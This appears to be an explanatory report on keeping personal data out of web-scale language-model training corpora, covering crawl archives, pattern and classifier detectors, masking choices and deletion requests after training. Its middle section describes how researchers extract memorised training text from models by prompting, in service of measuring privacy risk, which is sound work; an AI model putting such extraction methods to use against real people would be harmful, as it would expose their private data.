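# The limits of filtering personal data from web-scale training text, and what deletion requests require after training

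## How personal data gets from web pages into a language model

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on an enormous collection of documents, adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, to make the words that actually came next slightly more probable. Most of the documents are scraped from the public web, and these form the model's web corpus. The corpus contains news, computer code and encyclopaedia articles, but also a great deal that people have written about themselves and each other, such as CVs, obituaries, complaints about landlords and questions to strangers about medical symptoms. Data protection law treats much of this as personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether or not it contains a name or number.

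Developers who want to keep personal data out of a large language model (LLM) usually try to filter the corpus before training, by removing or masking the data. It is harder to deal with data that filtering misses and that the person concerned later asks the developer to delete. Privacy International's August 2024 explainer, *Large language models and data protection*, attributes companies' trouble with such requests to "how LLMs work".

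### From a forum post to a trained model

In an invented example, Marta Lindqvist, a school librarian in a small harbour town, joins a patients' forum a few weeks after she is diagnosed with multiple sclerosis. She describes her first symptoms and how her headmaster took the news, mentions that her brother has the same disease, and signs with her full name and an email address so that other patients can write to her. Two of them quote her in their replies.

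Some weeks later, a crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, copies the thread. Many developers start from the archive of Common Crawl, a nonprofit that has saved public web pages since 2007. Its August 2026 crawl alone holds 2.14 billion pages, or 360 tebibytes of uncompressed content.

If Marta deletes her post that autumn, the forum page changes but the archived copy does not. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) explained on Common Crawl's behalf that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. When a publisher asks for removal, Common Crawl leaves the pages out of later crawls and makes them inaccessible through its public search tools. Skrenta was responding to an article in The Atlantic, which, according to Press Gazette, had reported that text was still available from publishers whose removal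 requests Common Crawl had accepted. The two sides dispute whether Common Crawl misled anyone, but they largely agree about what remains in the files.

The developer then turns the raw pages into training text. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), a report on a Turkish model, describes a typical sequence. Software extracts the main text without the menus, checks the language, discards pages that look like junk, masks personal data, scores what remains for quality, and finally removes near-duplicate documents. Masking is one step in this automated process, and no person reads the pages.

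The masking step usually looks for a short list of identifiers. *The German Commons* (2025) describes a corpus of 154 billion tokens (the word fragments that models process) in which generic stand-ins replace email addresses, phone numbers, IP addresses, credit-card numbers, bank account numbers and web addresses. Masking these items in Marta's post would remove her email address but leave her name, her illness and her brother's illness.

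Then comes training. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, documented every stage for an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

- pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, mostly web text;
- "midtraining" on 100 billion tokens picked for quality, more than a fifth of them from Common Crawl again;
- a short stage that accustoms the model to long documents;
- post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

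For the larger version, with 32 billion weights, this took about 56 days on 1,024 specialised processors, and the team put the cost at $2.75 million. Developers then release the model, either as a file anyone can download or as a chat service. By then the web has changed. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), published that April, describes a model trained on crawls that end in October 2025, so a post deleted in November would still have been in the data.

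A year after the release, Marta types her name into a chatbot built on the model, reads an answer that mentions multiple sclerosis, and asks the developer to delete her data. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. *Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) notes that some American state laws grant similar rights. How far the right applies to a model that has already been trained is a separate legal question.

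### No column to delete

If a clinic held the same facts in a database, the request would be easy to carry out. Marta would have her own row, with her diagnosis in a labeled column, and a clerk could delete that row without changing any other patient's.

Free text has no such column. A reader has to understand "My legs went numb in the library again" to recognise it as health data, because no pattern of characters identifies it. Marta's information is also spread across several pages. The local paper names her as the librarian, a fun-run results page lists her age, and two other patients have quoted her post. Her thread also contains the headmaster's reaction, the stories of everyone who replied, and the diagnosis of her brother, who never wrote on the forum. If the developer deletes the whole thread, other people's writing is lost, but deleting only Marta's post leaves the quotations in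 place.

A model can also learn personal details that are scattered across differently worded passages. Wei and colleagues trained models on text containing invented biographies, and in one variant they used many paraphrases of each biography instead of exact copies. The models could still supply the personal details. At high repetition, an attacker who knew only the name did better against the larger model trained on paraphrases than against its counterpart trained on exact copies. A developer who searches for one exact passage can therefore miss much of the text from which the model learned about Marta.

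A person's email address is a direct identifier because it points to one person by itself. Their job, town and month of diagnosis are indirect identifiers. Each fits many people, but together they may fit only one. Names fall between the two categories because some are much more common than others. A country may have one Marta Lindqvist and several thousand John Smiths.

A detector is a rule or model that marks which stretches of text are personal data. Its precision is the share of the text it marks that is personal data, and its recall is the share of the personal data present that it marks. Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026), in *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, ran pattern-based detectors over the Pile, an older open corpus of 383 billion tokens, and checked a sample of the matches by hand. The detectors marked about 16.4 million email addresses, and the researchers estimated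 that 12.6 million were real, a precision of 77 per cent. Precision was about 22 per cent for North American phone numbers without a country code. One false match was 2147483647, which begins with a Dallas area code but is the largest value of a common type of integer in programming.

Subramani and colleagues gave no figure for recall, which is the figure that matters to Marta. To measure it, people must read whole documents and mark everything the detector missed, and showing the documents to enough annotators to do this would itself expose the data. Recall also depends on what counts as personal data. A detector that uses the German list finds Marta's email address and has perfect recall on the categories in that list. If her name, town, job and illness and her brother's illness also count, the detector has found one item out of six.

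### What it means for a model to memorise

An email address that filtering misses can do harm because models learn more than grammar and general knowledge from their training text. They can also reproduce particular strings from it, which is called memorisation. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) describes memorisation in a footnote as a statistical ability to generate such text in certain cases, without the model containing a copy of it. Extraction is getting a model to output a memorised string by prompting it.

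Researchers measure memorisation in two ways, each suited to a different question. One way is to give the model the text that preceded a string in the training data and check whether it outputs the string. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) defines a string *s* as extractable with *k* tokens of context if it follows a *k*-token passage *p* somewhere in the training data and the model, given *p* and always choosing the most probable next token, outputs *s*. In the paper's example, the training data contains "My phone number is 555-6789", and the model outputs the number when given the first four words. For Marta, the tester would enter her post up to the signature and check whether the model outputs her address.

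Most outsiders do not have the training text, so the other test does not require it. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) call a training example *extractable* if an adversary with no access to the training set can construct a prompt that makes the model produce it. They prompted open models with random five-token snippets of Wikipedia, then searched the training sets for the output and counted a match when at least 50 tokens in a row were identical. A snippet about a river might lead the model to produce a stranger's contact details. They use *discoverable* for memorisation found by prompting with the original preceding text, which the 2022 paper had called "extractable". The newer terms distinguish the two tests.

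Nasr and colleagues treat the discoverable rate as an upper bound on what a model has memorised, and the yield of actual attacks as a lower bound. But a model may have memorised more than the upper bound suggests, because the standard test takes a single answer, whereas a real user can ask again and get a different one. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) shows that counting over repeated queries finds more memorised text, and Carlini and colleagues found that longer prompts do too. If a developer tests for Marta's email address once and the model fails to produce it, the model might still produce it on the thousandth attempt. Both definitions also require verbatim output, so neither test would detect a model that tells a stranger, in different words from the source, that the librarian has multiple sclerosis.

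Repetition is one of two things that reliably increase memorisation. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset paper on the subject, calls this the most widely corroborated result in the literature. Training on each further copy of a string adjusts the weights to make that string more likely, but the effect grows faster than the number of copies. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, found that models generate a sequence that appears ten times in the training data about a thousand times as often as one that appears once. They had no explanation for such a steep increase. They also found millions of sequences with ten or more copies in two standard web corpora, even though the makers had already removed duplicate documents.

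Marta posted once, and models rarely regenerate text that appears only once in their training data. On a real forum, though, personal details would probably be repeated, because the software prints a member's signature under every message she writes. Developers also repeat some text deliberately. Ettinger and colleagues used a classifier to rate the quality of web text and repeated the highest-rated text up to seven times.

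The other is the size of the model. Carlini and colleagues found that a tenfold larger model reproduced 19 percentage points more of their test sequences, a sample they had weighted towards repeated text. To rule out that larger models simply guess better, they gave the same prompts to a model of similar size trained on different data. It completed about 6 per cent of them, against 40 per cent for the model trained on the text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) offers a likely reason: a model has a roughly fixed capacity for memorising and divides it among its training examples, so each example gets more capacity in a bigger model and less in a bigger corpus. The controlled insertions of Wei and colleagues are consistent with this. Their model with 8 billion weights memorised inserted text after fewer repetitions than the one with 1 billion, and memorisation of the same text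 was weaker in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion.

### Before, during and after training

A developer can act on Marta's data at three points. The first is before training, when the developer can filter the corpus and leave out sites that refuse crawlers. *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), a report on an open Swiss model, describes applying the refusals that site owners had posted by January 2025 to crawls from earlier years as well.

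During training, the developer can change how the model learns. The Apertus team used a modified training objective that strongly suppresses verbatim recall. Differential privacy, the more formal option, adds noise during training so that any one record has a provably bounded effect on the model.

Marta's deletion request arrives after training, when the developer can use only post-hoc methods, meaning anything done to the model or its outputs to meet such a request. The developer can retrain without the text, adjust the existing weights, or block certain answers.

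Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) based their argument in *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models* on that timing. They described data cleaning and differentially private training as "both requiring re-training the underlying LM", and wrote that each deletion request would require it again. They proposed adjusting the trained model's weights instead. Their claim about retraining needs testing, and one half of it is stronger than the other.

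Editing the corpus does not change the weights of a model already trained on it. Filtering could make a deletion request unnecessary only if it caught all the personal data before training. Jang and colleagues argue that it cannot, because whether information is private depends on context and people differ over what they consider private. Based on the time and cost reported for Olmo 3, fully retraining a model for each request would take about two months and several million dollars, and Olmo 3 is far smaller than the largest models.

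A new version of a model may still retain personal data that the earlier version absorbed. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that continues training from the earlier model's weights, so it started with whatever those weights had absorbed.

The claim is more debatable for differential privacy. If the noise limits each record's influence to almost nothing, there may be almost nothing to remove when a deletion request arrives, and retraining would be pointless. But the guarantee covers a single record, and Marta's data is spread across a forum thread, two quotations, a newspaper and a results page. Carlini and colleagues make the related point that differential privacy does not prevent memorisation of heavily duplicated data. Whether it spares a developer from retraining therefore depends on what counts as one record, which is not defined in advance for web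 pages as it is in a database.

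## Finding personal data in billions of documents

A developer has to find an email address before masking it, and a web-scale corpus is too large for anyone to read. *Dolma* (Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues, 2024) describes an open corpus of 4.4 billion documents. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) sorts the available detectors into hand-written rules, trained models that label text, and large language models that follow instructions. Their speeds differ by a factor of several thousand, which largely explains why most developers who filter at all use only the rules.

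### Patterns with validation rules

A regular expression formally describes a pattern of characters, and a program can use it to find every match in a text. Subramani and colleagues wrote one for phone numbers in the United States and Canada. It matches three digits, optionally in brackets, then three more and then four, with optional punctuation between the groups and no further digit at the end.

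Many strings match by accident, so the program then checks each match against a set of rules. It discards a match if the 20 characters before it contain a word such as "isbn", "patent" or "tracking". It also discards numbers with a non-existent area code, numbers that follow text with hardly any letters, and familiar placeholders such as 1234567890.

Pattern matching is fast because it doesn't require any understanding of the text. In *Redacting Personal Data*, Yashwant, Sharma and colleagues (2026) timed several detectors on 100 synthetic CVs of about 523 characters each, using an ordinary processor. Pattern matching took 0.20 milliseconds per CV and found every email address, phone number and date of birth, but it missed all 100 names of referees because names have no fixed shape. It found the applicants' own names only because the researchers had supplied them in advance. A developer filtering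 a web crawl has no such list, so pattern matching would miss a name like "Marta Lindqvist".

### Classifiers that label each token

A token classifier is a small neural network that splits text into tokens and uses the surrounding words to calculate how probable each label is for each token. In "ask for Marta Lindqvist", it should label "Marta" as the beginning of a name, "Lindqvist" as the end, and the other words as background. A decoding step then picks the most plausible sequence of labels for the whole text, so that an end-of-name label never appears without a beginning-of-name label before it.

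The network learns this from examples in which someone has already marked the personal data, and these are expensive to make. According to *The BigCode Project Governance Card* (2023), neither patterns nor commercial software met the project's requirements for computer code, so the project recruited 1,399 crowd-workers in 35 countries to mark examples for a classifier. *StarCoder* (Li, Ben Allal and colleagues, 2023) reports that they marked 22,950 items in 12,000 files. The classifier reached an F1 score of 90 per cent and did better than patterns, especially on secret keys. The F1 score combines precision and recall, and is low if either is low.

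Many tools combine the two methods. Presidio, an open-source tool originally developed by Microsoft, uses patterns for structured strings and a trained recogniser for names. In the CV test it took 37.59 milliseconds per document. A combination that ran only the name recogniser and used patterns for the rest took 13.48 milliseconds. Both found every item, including the referees.

That perfect score is weak evidence of how well the recogniser would work on web text. Yashwant and colleagues built their CVs from ten first names, ten surnames and five referees, all in one layout, and they added a list of exceptions to stop the recogniser from treating the "jack" in "pallet jack" as a person. In *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, Uppala (2026) ran Presidio with its default settings on a broader synthetic benchmark and got an F1 score of 0.431. The score was 0.273 on synthetic medical questions, which are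 closer to Marta's post.

### Language models as annotators

A large language model can do the same job from written instructions. Uppala asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to list all the personal data in a text as exact strings, then searched the text for each string to find its position. On the medical questions, GPT-4o found 94.9 per cent of the items, and its F1 score of 0.702 was the highest of the five detectors tested.

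The drawback is that this is slow. In *PRvL* (2025), eight language models used for redaction took between 1.5 and 7.9 seconds per 150 tokens, roughly the length of one of the synthetic CVs. Developers therefore tend to have a large model label each training example once, then train a much smaller classifier on those labels to process the documents. For example, Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, used GPT-5 Mini to annotate 1.12 million examples from 77 public datasets.

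### Why most corpora get only patterns

The table multiplies these timings by the number of documents in Dolma.

| Detector | Time per short document | 4.4 billion of them, one after another |
|---|---|---|
| Patterns and rules | 0.20 milliseconds | 10 days |
| Name recogniser plus patterns | 13.48 milliseconds | 1.9 years |
| Presidio | 37.59 milliseconds | 5.2 years |
| Large language model | 1.5 to 7.9 seconds | 200 to 1,100 years |

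Dolma's documents are about five times as long as the CVs, so the real times would be longer. Presidio would need about 20,000 processor-hours per terabyte of text at this speed. Soldaini and colleagues report that their toolkit ran a complete set of standard web filters in 122 processor-hours per terabyte. Adding Presidio would make the filtering take more than a hundred times as much processor time.

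Subramani and colleagues call tools like Presidio "infeasibly slow" for pretraining corpora, and say most developers either skip filtering personal data or fall back on pattern matching. But a large company could run Presidio at this scale. The work splits almost perfectly across computers, and at the speed in the CV test, fifty machines with 192 processor cores each would process all of Dolma in about a day. By comparison, training Olmo 3 occupied 1,024 specialised processors for eight weeks. The cost would be a serious obstacle for a university group, and most published filtering methods come from such groups.

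*The German Commons* is an exception because it used Presidio together with pattern matching, though only to look for structured items. Another exception is the BigCode project, which ran its classifier over the code used to train StarCoder.

### What patterns found in the Pile

The best public figures on pattern matching for personal data at this scale come from Subramani and colleagues' search of the Pile. They checked 250 matches of each type by hand and used the share that were real to estimate the number of real matches overall.

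| Type | Matches | Precision (per cent) | Expected to be real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 16.4 million | 77 | 12.6 million |
| IP addresses | 7.8 million | 57 | 4.4 million |
| Phone numbers without country code | 1.28 million | 22 | 278,000 |
| Phone numbers with +1 | 172,000 | 17 | 29,000 |

The figures in the last column are estimates. If the 250 email matches had been a simple random sample, the margin of error would be about five percentage points, or about 850,000 addresses, either way.

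Patterns work well for email addresses because few other strings contain an @ sign followed by a domain, but ten digits in a row can be many things besides a phone number. A developer who masked every match for a phone number without a country code would overwrite nearly a million strings that are not phone numbers to remove 278,000 that are. Subramani and colleagues found that this was still better than the phone pattern from *What's In My Big Data?* (2023), which had applied three patterns to ten corpora. The older phone pattern had a precision close to zero.

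The study measured precision but not recall, so the amount of personal data the patterns missed is unknown. A pattern that looks for an @ sign would miss an address written as "marta at example dot org", and a pattern for North American phone numbers would miss a French one. The 12.6 million is therefore an estimate of the real addresses that the patterns found, and the Pile must contain more.

### OpenAI Privacy Filter

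In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) released Privacy Filter, a token classifier that anyone can download. That August, de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2026) published the fullest account of it, *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter*, which describes how they built and tested it.

Privacy Filter began as a small language model that predicted the next token. Its developers replaced the layer that chooses a word with one that chooses a label. They also changed the network to use the text after each token, not only the text before it. The model has 1.5 billion weights but uses only about 50 million of them for each token, and it can run on a laptop. It labels a whole text in a single pass. Users can adjust the decoding step to favour recall over precision, or the reverse.

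It has eight categories: private persons' names, postal addresses, email addresses, phone numbers, web addresses, dates, account numbers, and secrets such as passwords. These cover Marta's name and email address but not her illness, her job or her brother's illness, so even a perfect run would leave details that together might identify her.

On PII-Masking-300k, a synthetic benchmark in six languages, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.980 and a precision of 0.940. The team counted tokens, so a partly detected name earned partial credit, and it left out benchmark categories with no equivalent among the eight. It also published a corrected score, for which GPT-5.4 reviewed strings that Privacy Filter had marked and the benchmark had not. GPT-5.4 judged about 10,000 of them to be personal data that the benchmark's makers had overlooked. When these were no longer counted as errors, precision rose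 to 0.968. GPT-5.4 also reviewed strings that Privacy Filter had missed, but people agreed with GPT-5.4's judgments only 85 per cent of the time, so the team did not change those labels.

Recall was much lower when the wording made the personal data harder to identify. Language models wrote simple English examples in which a clue, such as "This is my home landline number", came before the personal data, after it, or not at all.

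| Recall for | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Names | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone numbers | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Postal addresses | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

Web pages often print a phone number with no explanation, in a page footer or under a forum post. A classifier that relies on surrounding text may have little advantage over pattern matching in these cases, because a pattern matches the format of the number itself.

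The tests in other languages are harder to interpret. On synthetic text in 13 languages outside the benchmark, recall ranged from 0.801 for Hausa to 0.931 for Portuguese. Uppala got far worse results on a dataset of encyclopaedia-like sentences, with F1 scores of 0.038 for Persian and 0.027 for Ukrainian. Some of that gap may arise because Privacy Filter is designed to leave public figures' names alone, and many people in such sentences are public figures. But the English score on the same dataset was 0.397, so language or script matters too.

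In another test, which required a step of reasoning, a user explains early in a conversation that "marigold" will stand for an electricity account number, and much later writes that marigold is 7281-0543-98217. Recall fell as the distance between the two statements grew. De Bourcy and colleagues suggest that the training data contained too few such cases. The architecture also limits this distance, because each of the network's eight layers connects a token with at most 128 neighbours on either side. An explanation more than about a thousand tokens away therefore cannot affect the label.

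Outside tests with ready-made samples have also fallen short of the headline score. *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a precision of 0.619 and a recall of 0.627 on 100 synthetic examples that come with the model. Dates caused the most false alarms. The example email in OpenAI's announcement appears to include such an error, because the filter masks a product launch date even though OpenAI defines the date category as dates that identify a private person.

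De Bourcy and colleagues report that the model can miss uncommon names, regional naming conventions and initials, and can wrongly mask public organisations and places. In long or untidy documents it may start or end a mask in the wrong place. They describe it as "not an anonymization, compliance, or a safety guarantee" and advise users to test it on their own text first. Testing matters because the model's recall on synthetic medical and legal questions was 0.795 as released and 0.960 after further training on a tenth of that dataset.

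### Disagreement over the right answers

Every recall figure depends on someone's decision about what the detector should have found. To examine these decisions, Hsu and Berlin of Cisco wrote detailed definitions for 12 kinds of structured identifier, such as email addresses, passport numbers and tax numbers, but not names or postal addresses. An ambiguous string counts only if the text makes clear what it is. Hsu and Berlin then used GPT-5 Mini to relabel two existing benchmarks according to these definitions.

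In one of them, a newer dataset from the makers of PII-Masking-300k, the old and new labels disagreed heavily in five categories: credit card, driving licence, passport, social security and tax numbers. Of the examples that either set marked as positive, between 59 and 86 per cent, depending on the category, were positive only in the original set. One was "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", which the original labels mark as containing a passport number, although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. A word that names the category, such as "passport", appeared in 54.2 per cent of the examples that both sets marked and in 0.24 per cent of those that only the original set marked.

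The new labels are open to dispute, however. Hsu and Berlin showed a sample of the disputed cases to two other language models, whose answers matched the new labels 68 and 72 per cent of the time. Some of the remaining cases were numbers in a recognisable national format, such as Switzerland's for social security, with no explanation around them. The stricter definition suits a company that scans live messages and wants few interruptions, but it is less suitable for filtering a training corpus, because a passport number still belongs to someone even if the word "passport" doesn't appear near it.

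The choice of labels can greatly change a detector's measured score. Hsu and Berlin trained a small detector, with 141 million weights, and compared it with three larger ones. They ran each detector on 100,000 real chatbot conversations and set its threshold so that its false-positive rate, the share of clean texts it flags, was at most 0.1 per cent for any one category. Their detector then found 99.9 per cent of the email addresses in the disputed benchmark and 90.4 per cent of the phone numbers, by the new labels. For social security numbers, the same output scored 92.3 per cent by the new labels and 23.7 per cent by the original ones.

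The detector had an advantage on the new labels, because the model that produced them had also labeled the detector's training data using the same definitions. But it also had the highest recall in nine of 14 comparisons under the original labels. On one graphics processor, it handled about 60 conversations a second, compared with six for Privacy Filter. At those rates, a single processor would take about six months to process a billion similar texts with the smaller detector and just over five years with Privacy Filter. A thousand processors would finish the Privacy Filter job in two days.

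### Small error rates in a large corpus

A detector with 98 per cent recall would miss about 252,000 of the 12.6 million email addresses in the Pile, and a model trained on the filtered text might repeat some of them.

The calculation treats 12.6 million as the full number of addresses, but that figure covers only those that patterns can find. It also assumes that a score from synthetic text, averaged over eight categories, holds for email addresses on real web pages. In the clue tests, Privacy Filter's recall for email addresses alone was between 96.2 and 100 per cent, so it could miss anywhere from none to about 480,000 addresses. The Pile is also small by current standards. If addresses were equally common in the 5.9 trillion tokens used to pretrain Olmo 3, a filter with 98 per cent recall would miss nearly four million.

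These figures count occurrences rather than people, and the more often someone's address appears, the more likely the detector is to miss at least one copy. If its misses were independent, it would catch every copy of an address that appears ten times 82 per cent of the time, and every copy of one that appears fifty times only 36 per cent of the time. In practice, a detector that misses an address in one copy of a page will miss it in every identical copy. This is hardly better, because models memorise repeated strings most readily.

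False alarms grow with the corpus in the same way. A detector with a false-positive rate of 1 per cent flags ten million documents in a billion clean ones. Hsu and Berlin found phone numbers in 0.41 per cent of their chatbot conversations. At that rate, a corpus with a billion clean documents would have about 4.1 million more that contain phone numbers. If the detector had 98 per cent recall, it would flag about 14 million documents, and seven in ten of those would be clean. People could not sort them out afterwards, because checking the false alarms alone, at 30 seconds each, would take one person about 40 years of full-time work.

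A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more personal data. When Hsu and Berlin relaxed their limit on the false-alarm rate from 0.1 to 0.5 per cent, their detector's recall for phone numbers in the disputed benchmark rose from 90.4 to 99.1 per cent. In a billion clean documents, that change could produce four million more false alarms. The limit also applies to each category separately. With 12 categories at 0.1 per cent each, a detector could wrongly flag up to 12 million documents in a billion, if no document set off more than one false alarm.

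### An audit of a filtered web collection

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched DataComp CommonPool for personal data that remained after filtering. The dataset contains 12.8 billion image-caption pairs taken from Common Crawl's archives for 2014 to 2022. It is used to train models that handle images, and its main privacy filter is a program that finds and blurs faces. The audit shows what people find when they look closely at web data on this scale, but it is not a test of text filtering.

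The researchers downloaded a random 0.1 per cent of the collection, or 12.8 million pairs. They ran Presidio on the captions and on any text visible in the images, and it flagged names in 1.3 million captions. Many of its detections were wrong. For example, it flagged random sequences of digits as identity or account numbers. The researchers therefore used Presidio and keyword searches only to pick out candidates, which they then inspected by eye. They found credit cards, passports, driving licences, social security numbers and children's birth certificates among them.

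The researchers also estimated how many CVs of real people the collection contains. A keyword search found 3,770 candidates, of which 3,634 could still be downloaded. Of these, 805 were legible and not obviously fake. The researchers looked for each person online and accepted a match only if at least three details agreed, such as the job title, city and university. They confirmed that 168 of the CVs belonged to real people. Scaling this up to the whole collection gives between 136,000 and 200,000 such CVs, allowing for sampling error. The true number is probably higher, because the search used English keywords and the count excluded anyone without a public profile.

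Hong and colleagues estimate that at least 100 million images in CommonPool show a real human face that the face filter failed to detect. Its makers had measured its recall at about 90 per cent.

A text-only pipeline would not process a photograph of a CV, but it could include captions, which are ordinary web text. In 142 of the sampled image-caption pairs, the caption or the text in the image gave a person's full name together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation. A filter for email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses would not remove any of these details.

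## Masking, deduplication and training with noise

Once a detector has marked Marta's email address, the developer's usual choices are to drop the whole document, drop the website it came from, or replace the address with a tag or an invented one. Suppose her post contains the sentence "I'm Marta Lindqvist, I have MS, and you can write to me at marta@example.org", and that the detector finds both the name and the address, which is a generous assumption.

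| Choice | What the model trains on | What the model loses | What it can still learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the document | Nothing from the thread | The other patients' replies | Quotations of her post on other pages |
| Drop the source | Nothing from the forum | Everything anyone wrote there | The newspaper article and the race results |
| Mask with a tag | "I'm NAME, I have MS, and you can write to me at EMAIL" | Who is who, if every name gets the same tag | Her illness and the rest of her post |
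| Substitute | "I'm Karin Holm, I have MS, and you can write to me at karin@example.org" | Some accuracy, because the new details are false | The same, plus a false claim about any real Karin Holm |

Substitutes also make it harder for a reader to spot a real name that the detector missed, because it is mixed in with invented ones. When detected names are replaced with tags, any name that remains is probably real. The model trains on the missed name with either method.

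### What redaction costs the model

Pal, Bhargava and colleagues (2024), in *The Empirical Impact of Data Sanitization on Language Models*, made an early attempt to measure how replacing text with tags affects a model's performance. They redacted names, places, organisations, dates, times, card numbers, email addresses and even film titles, then fine-tuned two small models, BART and GPT-2, on original and redacted versions of standard tasks. BART classified the sentiment of film reviews equally well with and without redaction, at 93.7 per cent. Redaction lowered its score from 74.9 to 57.7 on a task that requires finding the answer to a question in a passage.

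They also gave redacted questions to larger models that had trained on ordinary text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, fell from 96.9 to 44.6 per cent on school maths problems. On puzzles in which seven people swap objects, it fell from 100 to 4.8 per cent, because nobody can tell who ends up with which object when every person is called NAME. When they left the names in and redacted only places, organisations and dates, the puzzle score rose to 93 per cent.

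These drops overstate the effect of masking a pretraining corpus, because many of the redacted questions no longer contained the information needed to answer them, and Pal and colleagues didn't pretrain any models. Soldaini and colleagues pretrained models on 150 billion tokens each and found that performance was the same whether they deleted personal data or replaced it with tags. They had expected this because their short list of patterns affected so little of the text. Masking email addresses therefore has almost no effect on a model's performance, but masking every name and date could reduce it a lot.

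Tags do the most damage to a model that has to recognise names. In *Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution*, a name recogniser trained on tagged text got an F1 score of zero on real text because it had learned to find the tags. One trained on randomly generated substitutes scored 0.656, against 0.960 for one trained on the original text. But *The Text Beside the Image* (2026), a study centred on medical data, reports that substitutes preserved more of a text's usefulness for tasks about individual words, while tags preserved more for tasks about whole documents, lowering the score by 0.038 compared with 0.072 for substitutes.

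### Replacement by a language model

Older tools take their substitutes from a fixed list or generate them at random. Researchers now ask a language model to rewrite the text. In *Anonymous-by-Construction*, Albanese, Ronco and D'Ippolito (2026) used two open models, with 7 and 20 billion weights, that they could run on their own machines. They prompted each model to go through the text word by word and replace names, addresses and numbers with realistic ones of the same type, such as "David Smith" for "John Doe". On a dataset of more than 10,000 customer-service conversations, both models replaced 99 per cent of the labeled personal data, compared with 56 per cent for Presidio.

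Albanese and colleagues tested whether the rewritten text was still useful for training by fine-tuning a small model to predict the sentiment of each original conversation, on a scale from -1 to 1, from the cleaned version alone. The average error was 0.029 with the larger rewriting model and 0.417 with a method that reached similar recall by deleting words. Presidio's error was also low, at 0.030, but the researchers attributed this to how little of the text it had changed.

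The method would need changes before use on a web corpus. The prompt has the models replace all numbers, including dates. This does little harm to a chat about a late parcel, but it would give the wrong year for historical events such as the French Revolution. The study measured how much personal data the models replaced but not how much harmless text they altered. Sentiment is also an easy test to pass, since it rarely depends on a name or an order number.

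In *Generative Data Refinement*, Jiang, Araújo and colleagues (2025) tested whether rewriting can preserve the facts that a model should learn. They generated descriptions of 10,000 fictional companies. Each company had a current chief executive, whose name counted as public, and an incoming one, whose name counted as private. They fine-tuned small models on three versions of the text and then asked the models about both executives.

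| Training text | Public facts recalled (per cent) | Private facts recalled (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 32 | 26 |
| Redacted by a commercial detector | 0 | 0 |
| Rewritten by a language model | 25 | 0 |

The detector removed every personal name, public or private. The rewriting model removed all the private facts and kept most of the useful ones. Its task was easier than it would be on the web, because the researchers had decided in advance which executive was private, and nobody has made that decision for the newspaper article that names Marta as the librarian.

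Jiang and colleagues estimate that rewriting a corpus could take up to about a third of the computing needed to train on it, which would be roughly $900,000 for a model like Olmo 3. A developer can reuse the cleaned corpus for later models, and a smaller rewriting model may be enough. A small model fine-tuned on 10,000 examples did better than the large one on the team's benchmark.

A realistic substitute for personal data can also belong to a real person. One example in Albanese and colleagues' prompt replaces a made-up Gmail address with "davidsmith@hotmail.com", which may well be someone's address.

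### What Dolma and FineWeb do

The makers of the large open corpora use much simpler methods. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) describes a widely used web corpus whose makers anonymised only email addresses and public IP addresses. *GlotCC* (2024), which describes a corpus for minority languages that uses the same software, gives the replacement values. Every email address becomes one of two addresses at example.com, a domain that nobody can register, and every IP address becomes one of six that didn't respond when the makers tried to contact them. The GlotCC team didn't mask phone numbers because patterns for finding them produce too many false matches.

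If a web page had five or fewer email addresses, IP addresses and phone numbers in total, Dolma replaced each with a tag, and if it had more, Dolma dropped the page. Of the 3.7 billion web pages, it tagged 0.02 per cent (about 750,000) and dropped 0.001 per cent (about 37,000). It dropped any Reddit post with even one such item, because posts are short. Dolma would therefore have dropped Marta's post if she had written it on Reddit, but would have masked only the address if she had written it on her patients' forum.

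Those shares look low. In the Pile, the patterns Subramani and colleagues used matched an email address about once every 23,000 tokens. At that rate, Dolma's web pages would contain about 100 million matches, but 750,000 pages with at most five matches each account for fewer than four million. The Pile's different mix of text and Dolma's other filters, which discard many pages, may explain part of the gap.

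Developers seldom drop a whole source because it contains personal data. The common reasons are that its content is unsafe or its owner objects to crawlers. *WanJuan-CC* (2024) describes discarding everything from a list of blocked domains as part of a filter for unsafe content, then using patterns to mask personal data in the remaining text.

### Apertus

Hernández-Cano and colleagues released Apertus in September 2025 and documented the most thorough treatment of personal data among these projects. Their masking is ordinary pattern matching that replaces email addresses, IP addresses and international bank account numbers with tags. The team left mathematical text and code unmasked because false matches are common there, so an email address in a code comment would stay.

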